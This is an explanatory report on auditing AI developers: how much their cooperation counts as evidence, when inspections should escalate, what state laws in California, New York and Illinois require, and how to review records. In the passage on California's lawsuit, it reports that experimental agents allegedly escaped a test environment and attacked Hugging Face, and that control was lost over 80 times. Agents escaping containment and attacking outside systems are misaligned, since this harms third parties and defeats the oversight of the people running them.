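# Developer cooperation as evidence in AI compliance audits, and when to escalate an inspection

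## What an AI compliance audit checks and how inspections become more intrusive

An AI compliance audit is an outside check on whether an AI developer (the company or other body whose AI work is being examined) complies with a law, a treaty or its own published safety commitments. The auditor may be a private firm, a nonprofit evaluator, a government regulator or, in principle, an international inspectorate. Auditors usually begin with documents, and may go on to interview staff, test the AI systems, and visit data centres and contractors. The practice is young. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, judged that AI systems get less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products or corporate accounts, and that most outside assessments still rely on public information.

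Suppose a developer has promised, in a published safety framework, that before its own staff start using any new model widely, it will test the model's ability to help someone build a biological weapon. An auditor asks for the test reports, the minutes of the meetings that approved internal use, and the policy in force at the time. The developer sends everything within a week, neatly indexed, and the reports carry the right dates.

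The contents give the auditor some evidence that the developer kept its promise, because a developer that had kept it would have papers like these. It is harder to tell whether the developer's readiness to send them is also evidence. The request covered particular documents about particular models, so the developer could have replied just as promptly and completely even if a research team had been using some other model untested.

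### Cooperation and compliance

Compliance means meeting the rule or commitment under audit. Cooperation means granting access, answering questions and supplying records. A developer can do both, only one, or neither.

Two of them match intuition. The cooperative complier ran its tests and opens its files to auditors, while the uncooperative violator skipped the tests and stalls the audit. People who treat openness as a good sign usually have these two in mind.

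A developer that breaks the rules while cooperating with auditors is a less familiar case, and it may not intend to deceive anyone. Its legal department may send every document in good faith while a team under deadline pressure runs an untested model that management doesn't know about. Or managers may know about the model and also know that nothing on the auditor's list concerns it. They then risk little by handing over what is on the list, while refusing would draw attention.

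An uncooperative complier is a developer that kept its promise but still refuses inspectors' requests. It may refuse because its test reports describe how to get dangerous answers out of a model, because its lawyers worry about who will see the documents after the inspectors do, or because a customer contract forbids disclosure.

An auditor sees only how the developer behaves toward the audit, and must infer from that what the developer did out of sight. A full reply to a document request is evidence of compliance only to the extent that a violator would have been less likely to give one. In the example above, it is not clear that a violator would have been less likely to reply in full.

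### Who can compel what

The meaning of a grant or refusal also depends on whether the developer had a choice, which varies a good deal across four settings.

In a voluntary assessment, the auditor cannot compel the developer to do anything, so the developer could have withheld any access it gives. Brundage and colleagues describe developers granting non-public access through custom contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees, and having substantial influence over the timing, scope and publication of the results. Even embedded assessments, in which outside evaluators get employee-like access, depend on such an agreement. If the developer refuses a request, the auditor can negotiate, disclose the gap if the contract allows it, or withdraw.

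When a statute requires an independent audit, the developer must hire an auditor and give them access to certain material, but the auditor is still a private party who cannot search premises or summon witnesses. If the developer withholds something, a public official has to enforce the duty, and that official may learn of the problem only from the audit report. Cooperation and compliance partly overlap here, because a developer that refuses the required access has broken the access rule, but the auditor still does not know whether it broke the safety rule.

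Regulators can often compel a company to provide evidence during an investigation. California's Attorney General served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in October 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures Following Hugging* (2026). The inquiry concerned an incident in July, when experimental OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. On 16 November the state sued, alleging public nuisance and breaches of California's Unfair Competition Law. According to the complaint, OpenAI had told the Attorney General's office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, the company said that it had engaged constructively with the office and would continue to do so. No court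 has ruled on the allegations, and OpenAI could have both cooperated with the office and committed the alleged violations.

Treaty verification also involves the state. In nuclear and chemical weapons inspections, inspectors' rights come from what states have agreed to, and the state must ensure that site operators give inspectors access. No treaty in force sets up such inspections for AI developers. If one did, a government might refuse access to protect its own secrets, even if the developer were willing to let inspectors in.

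### The inspection steps

An inspection step is one level of intrusiveness, and escalation means moving to a more intrusive one. Escalation is separate from referral, which means passing findings to a board or a government and which an auditor can do at any step. The table lists the steps in their usual order, as applied to the biological-weapons promise. Its last row covers related facilities, which are places or organizations outside the audited office where relevant work may occur.

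| Inspection step | What it can reveal | What it costs the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Document review | Whether test reports, approvals and policies exist, carry plausible dates and agree with one another | Time from legal and records staff; exposure of unpublished policies and test results |
| Staff interviews | Whether people followed the written procedure, and which models or decisions never reached paper | Hours from senior engineers; unplanned disclosure of research directions |
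| System access | Whether logs show the test running before internal use began, and whether the auditor's own tests give similar results | Engineers to set up and supervise the access; exposure of model internals; one more route for an intruder |
| Data-centre inspection | Whether the hardware ran large jobs that the developer's records omit | Escorts and possible interruption; exposure of hardware layout and physical security |
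| Inspection of related facilities | Whether an affiliate, cloud provider or testing contractor did undeclared work, or holds results that differ from the developer's copy | Negotiation with other companies, whose secrets and customers are also at stake |

Document review and interviews are limited by what the developer chose to write down and what its staff choose to say. Logs are harder to alter afterwards, although the developer usually controls those too. A contractor's copy of a test result is valuable because someone other than the developer holds it.

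The order is a rule of thumb, since reading one sensitive test report may expose more than walking through a server hall. How an auditor gets access matters as much as which step they take. Brundage and colleagues suggest, for instance, showing some material only to part of the audit team, on site and under a restrictive nondisclosure agreement. This is a form of managed access, which means inspection under agreed limits that protect secrets but still let the inspector answer the compliance question. Brundage and colleagues also warn that a conclusion about a fast-changing AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, so even an intrusive step settles that question only temporarily.

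The same authors grade audits on four "AI Assurance Levels", according to how much the auditor has to take on the company's word. Writing in January 2026, they put the best existing practice at the lowest level. They recommend the second level, which uses more non-public information and relies less on company statements, as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They consider the top two levels not yet feasible, technically or organisationally, and an auditor could rule out material deception by the company only at the highest level. Any audit available today therefore relies to some degree on the developer's good faith.

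### What three American states require

Three state laws make parts of this a legal duty: the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, usually cited as SB 315. Their heaviest duties apply to the same companies, those that train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and that had, with their affiliates, over $500 million in revenue the year before. Each must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which the laws define by reference to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. A developer that put the biological-weapons promise into its framework and then broke that promise would face a civil penalty in all three states.

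| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Summaries of risk assessments for models in internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | Same | Same |
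| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Highest civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |

An earlier version of California's bill, whose digest appears in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), would have required yearly third-party audits from 2030. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, the late date was meant to give the nascent AI auditing industry time to grow. The enacted text does not include the requirement. The state ordinarily receives only documents that the developer wrote: incident reports, summaries, and a public framework. The developer may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details from the framework, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns permit.

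New York's law is similar in this respect, but the office that will administer it is stronger. That office, a unit of the Department of Financial Services, may add reporting requirements by regulation. A new state-backed centre at Binghamton University will evaluate advanced AI systems and work with the unit on reviewing frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The state's Attorney General announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026). But the Act contains no express power to interview staff or inspect systems. The European Commission does have investigative powers over general-purpose models, including the power to evaluate them.

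Illinois was the first state to mandate independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Starting in 2028, or 90 days after first meeting the law's thresholds if that is later, a developer must hire a third-party auditor every year. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including staff with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result, but the developer still chooses and pays the auditor.

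The audit checks compliance with one section of the Act, which covers the framework, the public transparency reports, the internal-use summaries and the ban on materially false statements. The 72-hour reporting rule and the whistleblower protections are in other sections, so the mandatory audit does not cover them. It does cover incident handling indirectly, because the framework must describe how the developer identifies and responds to critical safety incidents.

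The Illinois Act entitles the auditor to "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published under the Act. The developer may restrict note-taking and copying, insist that the auditor read the material on its premises, and demand confidentiality. The Act contains no express right to interview anyone, test a model or enter a data centre. An auditor could argue that such a right follows from the duty to work to generally accepted auditing standards, or that logs and even a model count as "materials". Both arguments seem reasonable, but a developer could contest them. Employees might also not feel safe talking to an auditor, because the Act's whistleblower section protects certain staff only when they report serious dangers or violations to state or federal authorities or to designated people inside the company.

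The auditor could not easily write the required report from documents alone. The report must state whether the developer substantially complied, describe any material deviations and the reasons for them, and recommend improvements. It must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior people responsible for them have real authority, which would be hard to judge from an organisation chart. The report must list the audit personnel, disclose conflicts of interest, describe the methodology and the nature of the information reviewed, and carry the lead auditor's signature. When describing the information reviewed, the auditor could also record what the developer did not provide, although the Act does not specifically require this.

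Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General. DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, notes that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted version, which the developer only has to keep. A developer that fails to have the audit performed as the Act requires faces penalties. Obstructing an auditor is not a separate offence, so the Attorney General would presumably have to argue that an audit without the guaranteed access did not count as an audit. The maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million, which is 0.2 per cent of the revenue at which these duties begin.

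An auditor in Illinois in 2028 could thus receive every document on the list, which the law requires the developer to hand over, and have no clear right to anything else. Before signing, the auditor has to decide how strongly the developer's cooperation counts as evidence of compliance, and what would justify asking for the next, more intrusive step.

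## Working out how much cooperation should change the auditor's estimate

An auditor who holds every listed document, and has no clear right to more, still has to put some figure on the chance of a violation. Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, shows how far the developer's behaviour should move that figure. The rule is easiest to use with odds, which set the chance that something is true against the chance that it is false: a 10 per cent probability of violation is odds of 1 to 9. The University of Dundee's *Bayes’ rule*, a text on forensic science, gives this version:

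*odds of violation after the evidence = likelihood ratio × odds of violation before it*

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the developer is violating the rule, divided by its probability if the developer is complying. A ratio below 1 lowers the auditor's estimate of the probability of a violation, a ratio above 1 raises it, and a ratio of 1 leaves it unchanged.

Cooperation is evidence of compliance only if violators would cooperate less often than compliers. If 99 in 100 compliers and 99 in 100 violators hand over their files, the auditor learns nothing from receiving the files, though they may learn something from reading them. Heuer (1999), in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, described a procedure for this problem called *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*. Its users compare each piece of evidence with every hypothesis and discard any that has no diagnostic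 value because it fits all the hypotheses equally well.

### An illustrative example

Suppose the auditor is checking the promise to test every new model for biological-weapons risks before wide internal use, and starts with a 10 per cent probability that the developer broke it. All figures in this example are illustrative, because nobody seems to have measured how often complying and violating AI developers grant access. *Constrained Bayesian Networks* (2017), which applied Bayesian methods to nuclear treaty inspections, notes that data for setting such probabilities are hard to find in that field too.

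The auditor first asks for listed documents, which 98 per cent of compliant developers and 95 per cent of violators would supply. If the developer supplies them, the likelihood ratio is 95/98, or 0.97. Multiplying the prior odds of a violation, 1 to 9, by 0.97 lowers the auditor's estimate only slightly, from 10 per cent to 9.7 per cent.

Now suppose the auditor asks instead to arrive unannounced and read any logs they choose, rather than a sample picked by the developer, and that 90 per cent of compliers would agree but only 45 per cent of violators. If the developer agrees, the ratio is 0.5, so the odds of a violation fall to 1 to 18 and the estimate drops from 10 per cent to 5.3 per cent.

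Every row of the table starts from the same 10 per cent.

| What the developer does | Share of compliers | Share of violators | Likelihood ratio | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplies the documents | 98% | 95% | 0.97 | 9.7% |
| Refuses the documents | 2% | 5% | 2.5 | 22% |
| Grants log access | 90% | 45% | 0.5 | 5.3% |
| Refuses log access without explanation | 10% | 55% | 5.5 | 38% |
| Refuses log access, where 40% of compliers would refuse for security reasons | 40% | 55% | 1.4 | 13% |

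An auditor learns far more when a developer refuses to hand over documents than when it agrees, because refusals are so rare. More generally, the estimates that would follow each possible answer to a request, weighted by how likely each answer is, must average to the estimate the auditor started with. The developer in this example has an 85.5 per cent chance of granting log access, which would take the estimate to 5.3 per cent, and a 14.5 per cent chance of refusing, which would take it to 38 per cent. The weighted average is the original 10 per cent. An auditor who would raise the estimate after a refusal must therefore lower it after consent, although the reduction may be tiny where nearly everyone consents.

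The last row shows how much the estimate depends on compliers' behaviour. If 40 per cent of them would refuse for security reasons, a refusal raises the estimate only to 13 per cent. Consent is also weaker evidence in that case, because only 60 per cent of compliers would grant access, while the figure for violators is still 45 per cent. A grant therefore lowers the estimate to 7.7 per cent instead of 5.3. An auditor cannot use this calculation to determine whether a particular developer's security reason is genuine.

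### Consent and findings are separate evidence

The 5.3 per cent is the estimate when the developer agrees, before anyone has opened a log. The auditor's findings from the logs need their own likelihood ratio.

Suppose the search has a 60 per cent chance of revealing a violation if there is one (its detection power) and a 5 per cent false alarm rate, so one complier in 20 has something in its logs that looks like a violation but isn't. A clean result then has a 40 per cent chance if the developer is violating the rule and a 95 per cent chance if it is complying. That ratio, 0.42, lowers the estimate from 5.3 per cent to 2.3 per cent. If the search raises an alarm, the ratio is 60/5, or 12, and the estimate rises from 5.3 per cent to 40 per cent, even after counting the developer's earlier openness in its favour.

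Auditors who treat access and a clean result as a single piece of evidence ("they let us in and we found nothing") lose track of how good the search was. If the search has a detection power of 5 per cent and a false alarm rate of 5 per cent, a clean result has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the estimate would stay at 5.3 per cent however many weeks the team had spent reading.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, cooperated a good deal with a recent review, but the findings were not all reassuring. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, interviewed employees and analysed internal data over about 11 weeks, and described its access as unprecedented, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risks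 from its mid-July models were low, but also considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anyone who had treated the access as a substitute for the findings would have missed the second conclusion.

### When violators copy compliers

The example assumes that half as many violators as compliers grant log access. Costly signalling theory gives reasons to expect either such a gap or none.

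The economist Michael Spence started this literature in 1973 with a model of hiring in which employers can see applicants' education but can't directly see their ability. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) summarises the result. Able and less able applicants sort themselves by education only if education is so much harder for the less able to get that they have no incentive to pretend. If it is equally hard for both groups, both get the degree or neither does, and the employer learns nothing from it.

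A signal's credibility therefore depends on how much a dishonest sender would lose by sending it. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, made this point about states that try to convince others of their peaceful aims. A signal can be credible even if an honest sender loses nothing by sending it. The dishonest sender's loss should be measured net of whatever it gains by looking honest.

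Carried over to audits, this suggests a rough calculation. A violator that knows about its violation will probably grant access if

*chance that the step exposes the violation × loss if exposed < loss from refusing.*

A violator will send listed documents about other models when asked, because the chance that they expose it is close to zero. Unannounced log access might have a 60 per cent chance of exposing it, so it agrees only if refusing would do it more than 60 per cent as much harm as exposure would. That will be true of some violators and not others, which could produce a figure like 45 per cent for the share that agree.

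Many expensive measures cost a violator no more than they cost a compliant developer. In October 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered a critic with a list of safety measures that he called very costly to the company commercially. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reproduces the list. It included biological safeguards so strict that they put off legitimate biologists, and a delay of some months before the general release of a powerful model. These costs are real and may be good evidence of the company's general priorities. But they would have been just as high for a developer that had skipped a particular internal test, so an auditor checking whether the company ran that test should give them little weight.

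*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) asks how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. It divides the costs of such signals into four types, following Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*. The sender bears sunk costs, such as an audit fee, immediately and regardless of what it does later. It also bears installment costs regardless, but over time, such as the expense of keeping a desk for embedded evaluators. It bears "tying hands" costs only if it breaks its word, such as the embarrassment a company would face for withdrawing access it had publicly pledged. Reducible costs work like a deposit that the sender pays up front and recovers by behaving well.

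Patell and Guest argue that an aggressive state will always copy a restrained one's sunk and installment costs, because it has even more to gain from being trusted. Similarly, a violating developer pays as much as a compliant one for audit fees and desks, and wants a good report at least as badly. Pledges and deposits are more promising, because the prospect of a later penalty should restrain an AI developer more than it would the state Patell and Guest describe. That state might become too powerful for anyone to punish, whereas a company in Illinois remains within reach of the courts.

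The terms of access also change what a violator would risk. In October 2026, two weeks before the review of Anthropic's automated research, another METR team published Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). That team worked only from the company's internal report, and Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, though it redacted nothing. A violator could accept such terms fairly safely, since it would have written the only document under review and could block publication. Consent to the later review's 11 weeks of data analysis and staff interviews should therefore count for more than consent to the narrower review, even though the same company gave both to the same nonprofit.

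*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) uses the word "fakeability" for how easy or hard it is to send a signal without doing the thing it stands for. Joining an audit scheme is very fakeable when everyone joins. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in the pilot exercise behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). In October, leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other major labs signed a White House accord that committed them to external auditors, while the companies kept considerable control over what outsiders could see, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Taking part therefore doesn't help an auditor distinguish between the participants, though staying out would set a company apart from them.

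Honest senders can make imitation easier without meaning to. Yoder notes that peaceful states often avoid the most convincing gestures, such as cutting their own forces, because those gestures leave them exposed to third parties. They send weaker signals instead, which hostile states can copy. AI developers have the same difficulty with security. *Decoding Intentions*, a summary from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, lists tension between transparency, privacy and security among the trade-offs of costly signals. The example's last row shows the effect: when careful compliers stop granting log access, consent carries half as much weight as evidence. An auditor can recover some of that weight by offering managed access, which gives compliers less reason to refuse.

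Even a convincing signal is limited in what it covers and how long it stays reliable. A developer might open its logs on biological testing because its record there is excellent, while its incident reporting is poor. Yoder discusses a similar problem among states, which have reason to cooperate on secondary issues and present that as proof of good intentions overall. Patell and Guest add that a sender's intentions can change after the signal, as staff leave or change their minds, so consent given in March is evidence about the developer only as it was then.

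### Why compelled cooperation says less

A legal duty to cooperate increases the penalty for refusing, so some violators who would otherwise have refused will cooperate. Suppose a law with serious penalties raised the share of developers granting log access to 99 per cent among compliers and 90 per cent among violators. If a developer granted access, the auditor's estimate of the probability of a violation would fall only from 10 per cent to 9.2 per cent. If the developer refused, the estimate would rise to 53 per cent, because hardly any compliers would refuse.

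In Illinois, the maximum fine for a first violation is the same whether the developer broke its framework or failed to have a proper audit. If only fines mattered, a violator that expected the maximum fine for refusing an auditor would do better to cooperate and take a 60 per cent chance of the same fine for being caught. In practice, the loss of reputation probably matters more than either fine, and documents are all that the law clearly guarantees the auditor. Yoder makes the general point that weak states watched by strong ones tend to cooperate whatever their aims, so their behaviour is a poor guide to what they would do if unconstrained.

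Criminal law offers a close parallel. Seidmann and Stein's *The Right to Silence Helps the Innocent* (2000) argues that a suspect's right to silence protects people who are telling the truth. Without it, guilty suspects who thought their lies would go undiscovered would claim innocence, just as innocent suspects do. Courts would then discount every uncorroborated claim of innocence, including the true ones. When suspects have the right, some of the guilty choose silence, which makes the claims of those who speak more believable.

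The evidence for this theory is disputed. The law professor Bibas objected that it predicts rational suspects will stay silent, when roughly 80 to 90 per cent of suspects talk to the police. Seidmann built a formal model in *The Effects of a Right to Silence* (2005) and reported that the best data rejected competing models but not this one. In another model, from *The Miranda Right to Silence in Criminal Trial* (2005), guilty defendants choose silence more often only if they are perfectly confident that nobody will hold it against them. Auditors are unlikely to offer developers that assurance, and most probably shouldn't. They should therefore expect knowing violators to imitate compliers wherever imitation is easy, above all in written statements and prepared interviews.

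Compelling access removes most of the evidence that a developer's consent would provide, but it can still be well worth doing because logs are harder to fabricate than explanations. Out of 100 violators, a voluntary request would give the auditor access to the logs of 45, and a search with 60 per cent detection power would expose 27. Compelled access would reach the logs of 90 and expose 54, if the search worked equally well.

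### Counting the same evidence twice

When auditors apply Bayes' rule to several pieces of evidence, they can multiply the likelihood ratios only if each ratio takes account of the evidence before it. If the developer promptly answers 20 document requests, multiplying together 20 ratios of 0.97 gives 0.54 (using the unrounded figure), which would lower the estimate from 10 per cent to 5.6 per cent. Twenty routine replies would then seem almost as reassuring as unannounced access to the logs.

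The replies aren't independent, because they presumably all follow from one legal department's policy of answering document requests. After the first few replies, the auditor could have predicted the rest. The right ratio for the twentieth reply compares the probability that a violator that has already sent 19 replies will send another with the same probability for a complier. Both probabilities are close to 100 per cent, so the ratio is close to 1.

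Auditors can make the same mistake with refusals, and the results are worse. If one lawyer blocks log access at three data centres, an auditor who treats these as three independent refusals multiplies the odds of a violation by 5.5 three times and estimates a 95 per cent probability. If all three refusals came from a single decision, the correct estimate is still 38 per cent.

Searches can overlap too. Two teams that read the same logs will both miss a model that ran on an unlogged machine. A second search adds most when it would fail for different reasons from the first. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six "largely independent" layers of verification for treaties on large-scale AI, so that one may catch what another misses. They include security features in chips, separate monitoring devices, interviews and whistleblower programmes.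 Accomplices who can lie without detection could undermine the interviews, for example, but their lies would not change the readings of a power meter in a data centre. An auditor can at least sketch which observations share a cause. A Bayesian network is a formal version of this sketch, with arrows showing which events influence which, though its user still has to supply the probabilities.

### Violators who consent may have little left to find

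The other common error is to overestimate how often a search will detect a violation. An auditor might test a search method on known violations, find that it catches 60 per cent of them, and use that figure for a developer that has just agreed to the search. But violators choose whether to agree, and they have most reason to open their logs when they have cleaned them or done the work somewhere else. Similarly, in Seidmann and Stein's model, guilty suspects speak when they expect their lies to go undetected.

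Suppose the search would catch 60 per cent of all violators but only 20 per cent of those who consent to it. It would then have caught about 93 per cent of the violators who refused, which would explain why they refused. A consenting developer has an 80 per cent chance of a clean result if it is violating the rule and a 95 per cent chance if it is complying. A clean result therefore lowers the auditor's estimate of the chance of a violation from 5.3 per cent to 4.5 per cent. The naive calculation gave 2.3 per cent, which would have understated the remaining risk by about half.

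Giving no notice helps because the violator has less time to clean up. Testing the method under realistic conditions also helps. A colleague who knows a search is coming could hide a mock violation, and the auditor could see how often the team finds it.

The opposite problem arises when a violator's managers don't know about the violation, since they will decide about log access as a complier would. Suppose half of all violators are in this position and 90 per cent of them grant access, while the other half still grant it 45 per cent of the time. Consent then lowers the estimate only to 7.7 per cent. But nobody at a company whose managers are unaware has hidden anything from the auditor, so an ordinary search may work fairly well.

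### Should consent carry any weight?

The best argument for ignoring cooperation altogether is that a capable violator can stage it. Scher and Thiergart (2024) designed the proposals in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* to withstand well-resourced states that are trying to cheat, and wanted governments to verify compliance instead of relying on goodwill. Companies have fewer resources than states, but they know their own systems far better than any visiting auditor.

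Giving credit for cooperation also makes faking it more attractive. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* observes that everyone wants the benefits of making a commitment without the burden of following through. Once violators learn that offering log access halves an auditor's suspicion, more than 45 per cent of them may find a way to offer it. If the share rose to 90 per cent, consent would no longer be evidence of compliance. The 45 per cent is itself a guess, and an auditor whom the developer chose and pays, as in Illinois, has an obvious reason to guess in the developer's favour.

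This zero-weight view is almost exactly right for the document request, since the difference between 10 per cent and 9.7 per cent has no practical importance. It also does better with the logs than one might expect. An auditor who ignores consent, runs a search that finds nothing, and wrongly credits that search with 60 per cent detection power arrives at 4.5 per cent, which is also the correct answer when only 20 per cent of consenting violators would be caught. The match is exact only because of the figures chosen, but the two errors will generally pull in opposite directions, since ignoring consent makes the estimate too high and overrating the search makes it too low.

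The zero-weight view fails for refusals. If violators and compliers grant access equally often, they also refuse equally often, so an auditor who finds the log room locked without explanation should keep the estimate at 10 per cent. Few people would accept that. Baker and colleagues mention that inspectors could presume a violation when a party won't cooperate, as in nuclear non-proliferation. Penalising refusals while giving no credit for consent may be a sensible way to discourage refusals, but the auditor would still need to estimate the probability of violation.

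The alternative is to weight cooperation in proportion to how much a violator would lose by cooperating. This follows from Yoder's account of credible signals. Nobody knows what share of violators would open their logs, but an auditor can often work out from the design of the search and the penalties that would follow what a violator would lose by opening them. This approach also gives developers a reason to offer access that might expose them, when they would otherwise do best to offer whatever looks impressive.

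This view ranks the steps in the example correctly, giving almost no weight to documents and a good deal to logs. Taken literally, though, it goes wrong when compliers also have something to lose by cooperating. If 40 per cent of them would refuse log access for security reasons, a violator risks as much as before by consenting, yet consent now moves the estimate only to 7.7 per cent. The weight given to cooperation has to depend on how much more a violator would lose by it than a complier would, after allowing for the consequences of refusing. It also has to depend on what the violator believes the search will find. A violator that knows its logs are clean loses nothing by opening them, however dangerous the step looks to the auditor, and one that doesn't know about its violation doesn't weigh the risk at all.

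With those corrections, the cost-based view seems better than the zero-weight view, because it can account for refusals and gives nearly the same answer where the zero-weight view is right. The auditor still has to judge how violators behave, which nobody can check directly, and experience from older inspection regimes only partly makes up for that.

An auditor who doesn't know how many violators would grant log access can work with a range. If the share is anywhere from 45 to 85 per cent, consent alone leaves the estimate between 5.3 and 9.5 per cent. A clean search then lowers it to between 2.3 and 4.2 per cent if the search would actually detect 60 per cent of violators who consent, and to between 0.6 and 1.1 per cent if it would detect 90 per cent. An auditor who is unsure about the developer's motives would therefore usually do better to improve the search, and to base the level of escalation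 on the consequences of missing a violation.

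## Reviewing documents and interviewing staff

Improving the search starts with documents and interviews, which may be all that a developer allows. Financial auditors follow detailed rules about what a company's own documents and statements can prove. Many of those rules carry over to AI records, and they help explain why an auditor who has read every listed document still needs to talk to staff whom the developer did not pick.

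### How financial auditors rank evidence

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of listed companies in the United States. Under its standard on audit evidence, *AS 1105*, information from a knowledgeable source outside the company is generally more reliable than information from inside it. Evidence that auditors obtain directly is more reliable than evidence they get through someone else, and originals are more reliable than copies. Answers from the company's staff are not enough on their own to support a conclusion about whether a control works.

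The table roughly applies this ranking to the promise to test every new model for biological-weapons risks before wide internal use, with the most reliable evidence at the top.

| Evidence that the test came first | Who made it | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor's test report, sent straight to the auditor | An outside company | The contractor knows only about the models it received |
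| Log entries that the auditor extracts | The developer's systems | Staff may have edited the log, or run a model where nothing logged it |
| Contractor's test report, forwarded by the developer | An outside company | The developer may have changed it, or held back a second report |
| Test report from the developer's files | The developer's testing team | Someone may have written or dated it afterwards |
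| Manager's answer or signed statement | Management | The manager may not know, or may lie |

This ranking is harder to use on an AI developer than on an ordinary company. A financial auditor who doubts a cash balance can write to the bank, which keeps its own record. When a developer tests its own model on its own computers, there may be no record anywhere else, so the auditor will often have nothing to put in the top row. Preferring originals also helps less with electronic files, whose reliability depends on who could have changed them and whether a change would leave a trace.

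Reading more documents doesn't solve this problem. Under AS 1105, more evidence of the same type cannot make up for poor quality, so an inspector who reads 50 test reports from the developer's files still can't tell whether the developer left another model untested.

Auditors in more than 130 jurisdictions use standards from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). In August, IAASB (2026) proposed a revision of its evidence standard, ISA 500. The existing standard applies for now, as IAASB's *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) sets a target of late 2027 for the final version. The board's revised fraud standard, IAASB's *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* (2025), is finished and covers accounting periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026.

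The fraud standard separates honest errors from deliberate ones. Methods that are good at finding honest errors may still miss fraud. Auditors are more likely to miss fraud by managers than fraud by other employees, since managers can often alter the records or override the controls. In an AI audit, too, ordinary records are more likely to be intact if managers don't know about the violation.

Auditors must also design their procedures without bias towards confirming or contradicting management, according to IAASB's *The Auditor's Responsibilities Relating to Fraud in an Audit of Financial Statements* (2025), a fact sheet on the revised standard. A request for "evidence that each model passed its test before launch" fails this requirement, because a developer can answer it fully by sending only the favourable cases. A request for the date each model was tested and the date anyone outside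 the training team first used it could produce evidence that supports or contradicts the developer's account.

### Why auditors still ask for signed assurances

Financial auditors ordinarily obtain written representations, which are signed statements from management about matters that affect the audit. PCAOB's *AI 21* ("AI" here means "auditing interpretation") notes that these matters include violations and possible violations of law.

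A manager's signed statement is only slightly stronger evidence that the developer complied than the manager's spoken answer, because both come from the same person, with the same knowledge and interests. Managers have the same reasons to sign a statement as to hand over listed documents, whether or not they know about a violation.

The statement has other uses. It commits management to one account on one date, so the developer cannot later claim that the auditor misunderstood a conversation. Someone who has to sign may also make enquiries they would otherwise have skipped, and this will uncover some unknown violations. If other evidence later contradicts the statement, the auditor has a precise discrepancy to investigate.

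These benefits depend on the wording. "We comply with our safety framework in all material respects" is hard to contradict because it can be interpreted in so many ways. An auditor would do better to ask for a specific statement, such as "The attached list includes every model that more than 20 employees used between 1 January and 30 June. Each had completed the biological-weapons test by the date shown. We searched the following systems to compile the list." The heads of research, safety and computing could each sign for the part they know about. If one of them asks to narrow the wording, the auditor should find out why before accepting the change.

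### Checking a developer's records

Before requesting anything, the auditor has to turn the promise into conditions that can be checked against records. Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* that audit criteria must let an auditor reach an unambiguous opinion from evidence that is obtainable during the audit. "Before wide internal use of any new model" doesn't yet meet that standard. The auditor and developer need to settle how many users count as wide use, whether a retrained variant of an old model is new, and whether the test must be finished or merely under way. They should settle this before anyone sees the records, because afterwards the developer will know which definition suits it.

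The next task is to define everything the promise covers, in this case every model that came into internal use during the period. Developers will normally supply a list. AS 1105 requires auditors to test whether information produced by the company is accurate and complete, or to test the controls meant to keep it so. To check accuracy, the auditor takes each model on the list with a recorded test and looks in the logs for evidence that the test ran on that date. The completeness check starts from the logs instead, and the auditor confirms that every model in use there has an entry on the list.

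An auditor who only checks the safety team's list against the logs can confirm that every recorded test took place and still miss every untested model. To find those models, the auditor needs to start from a second source, compiled for a different purpose, and check it against the list. Possible sources include the software that allocates computing jobs, the permissions that let employees use each model, storage records for model files, and internal bills that charge computing time to teams. People who kept a model off the list may have overlooked its entries in these other records.

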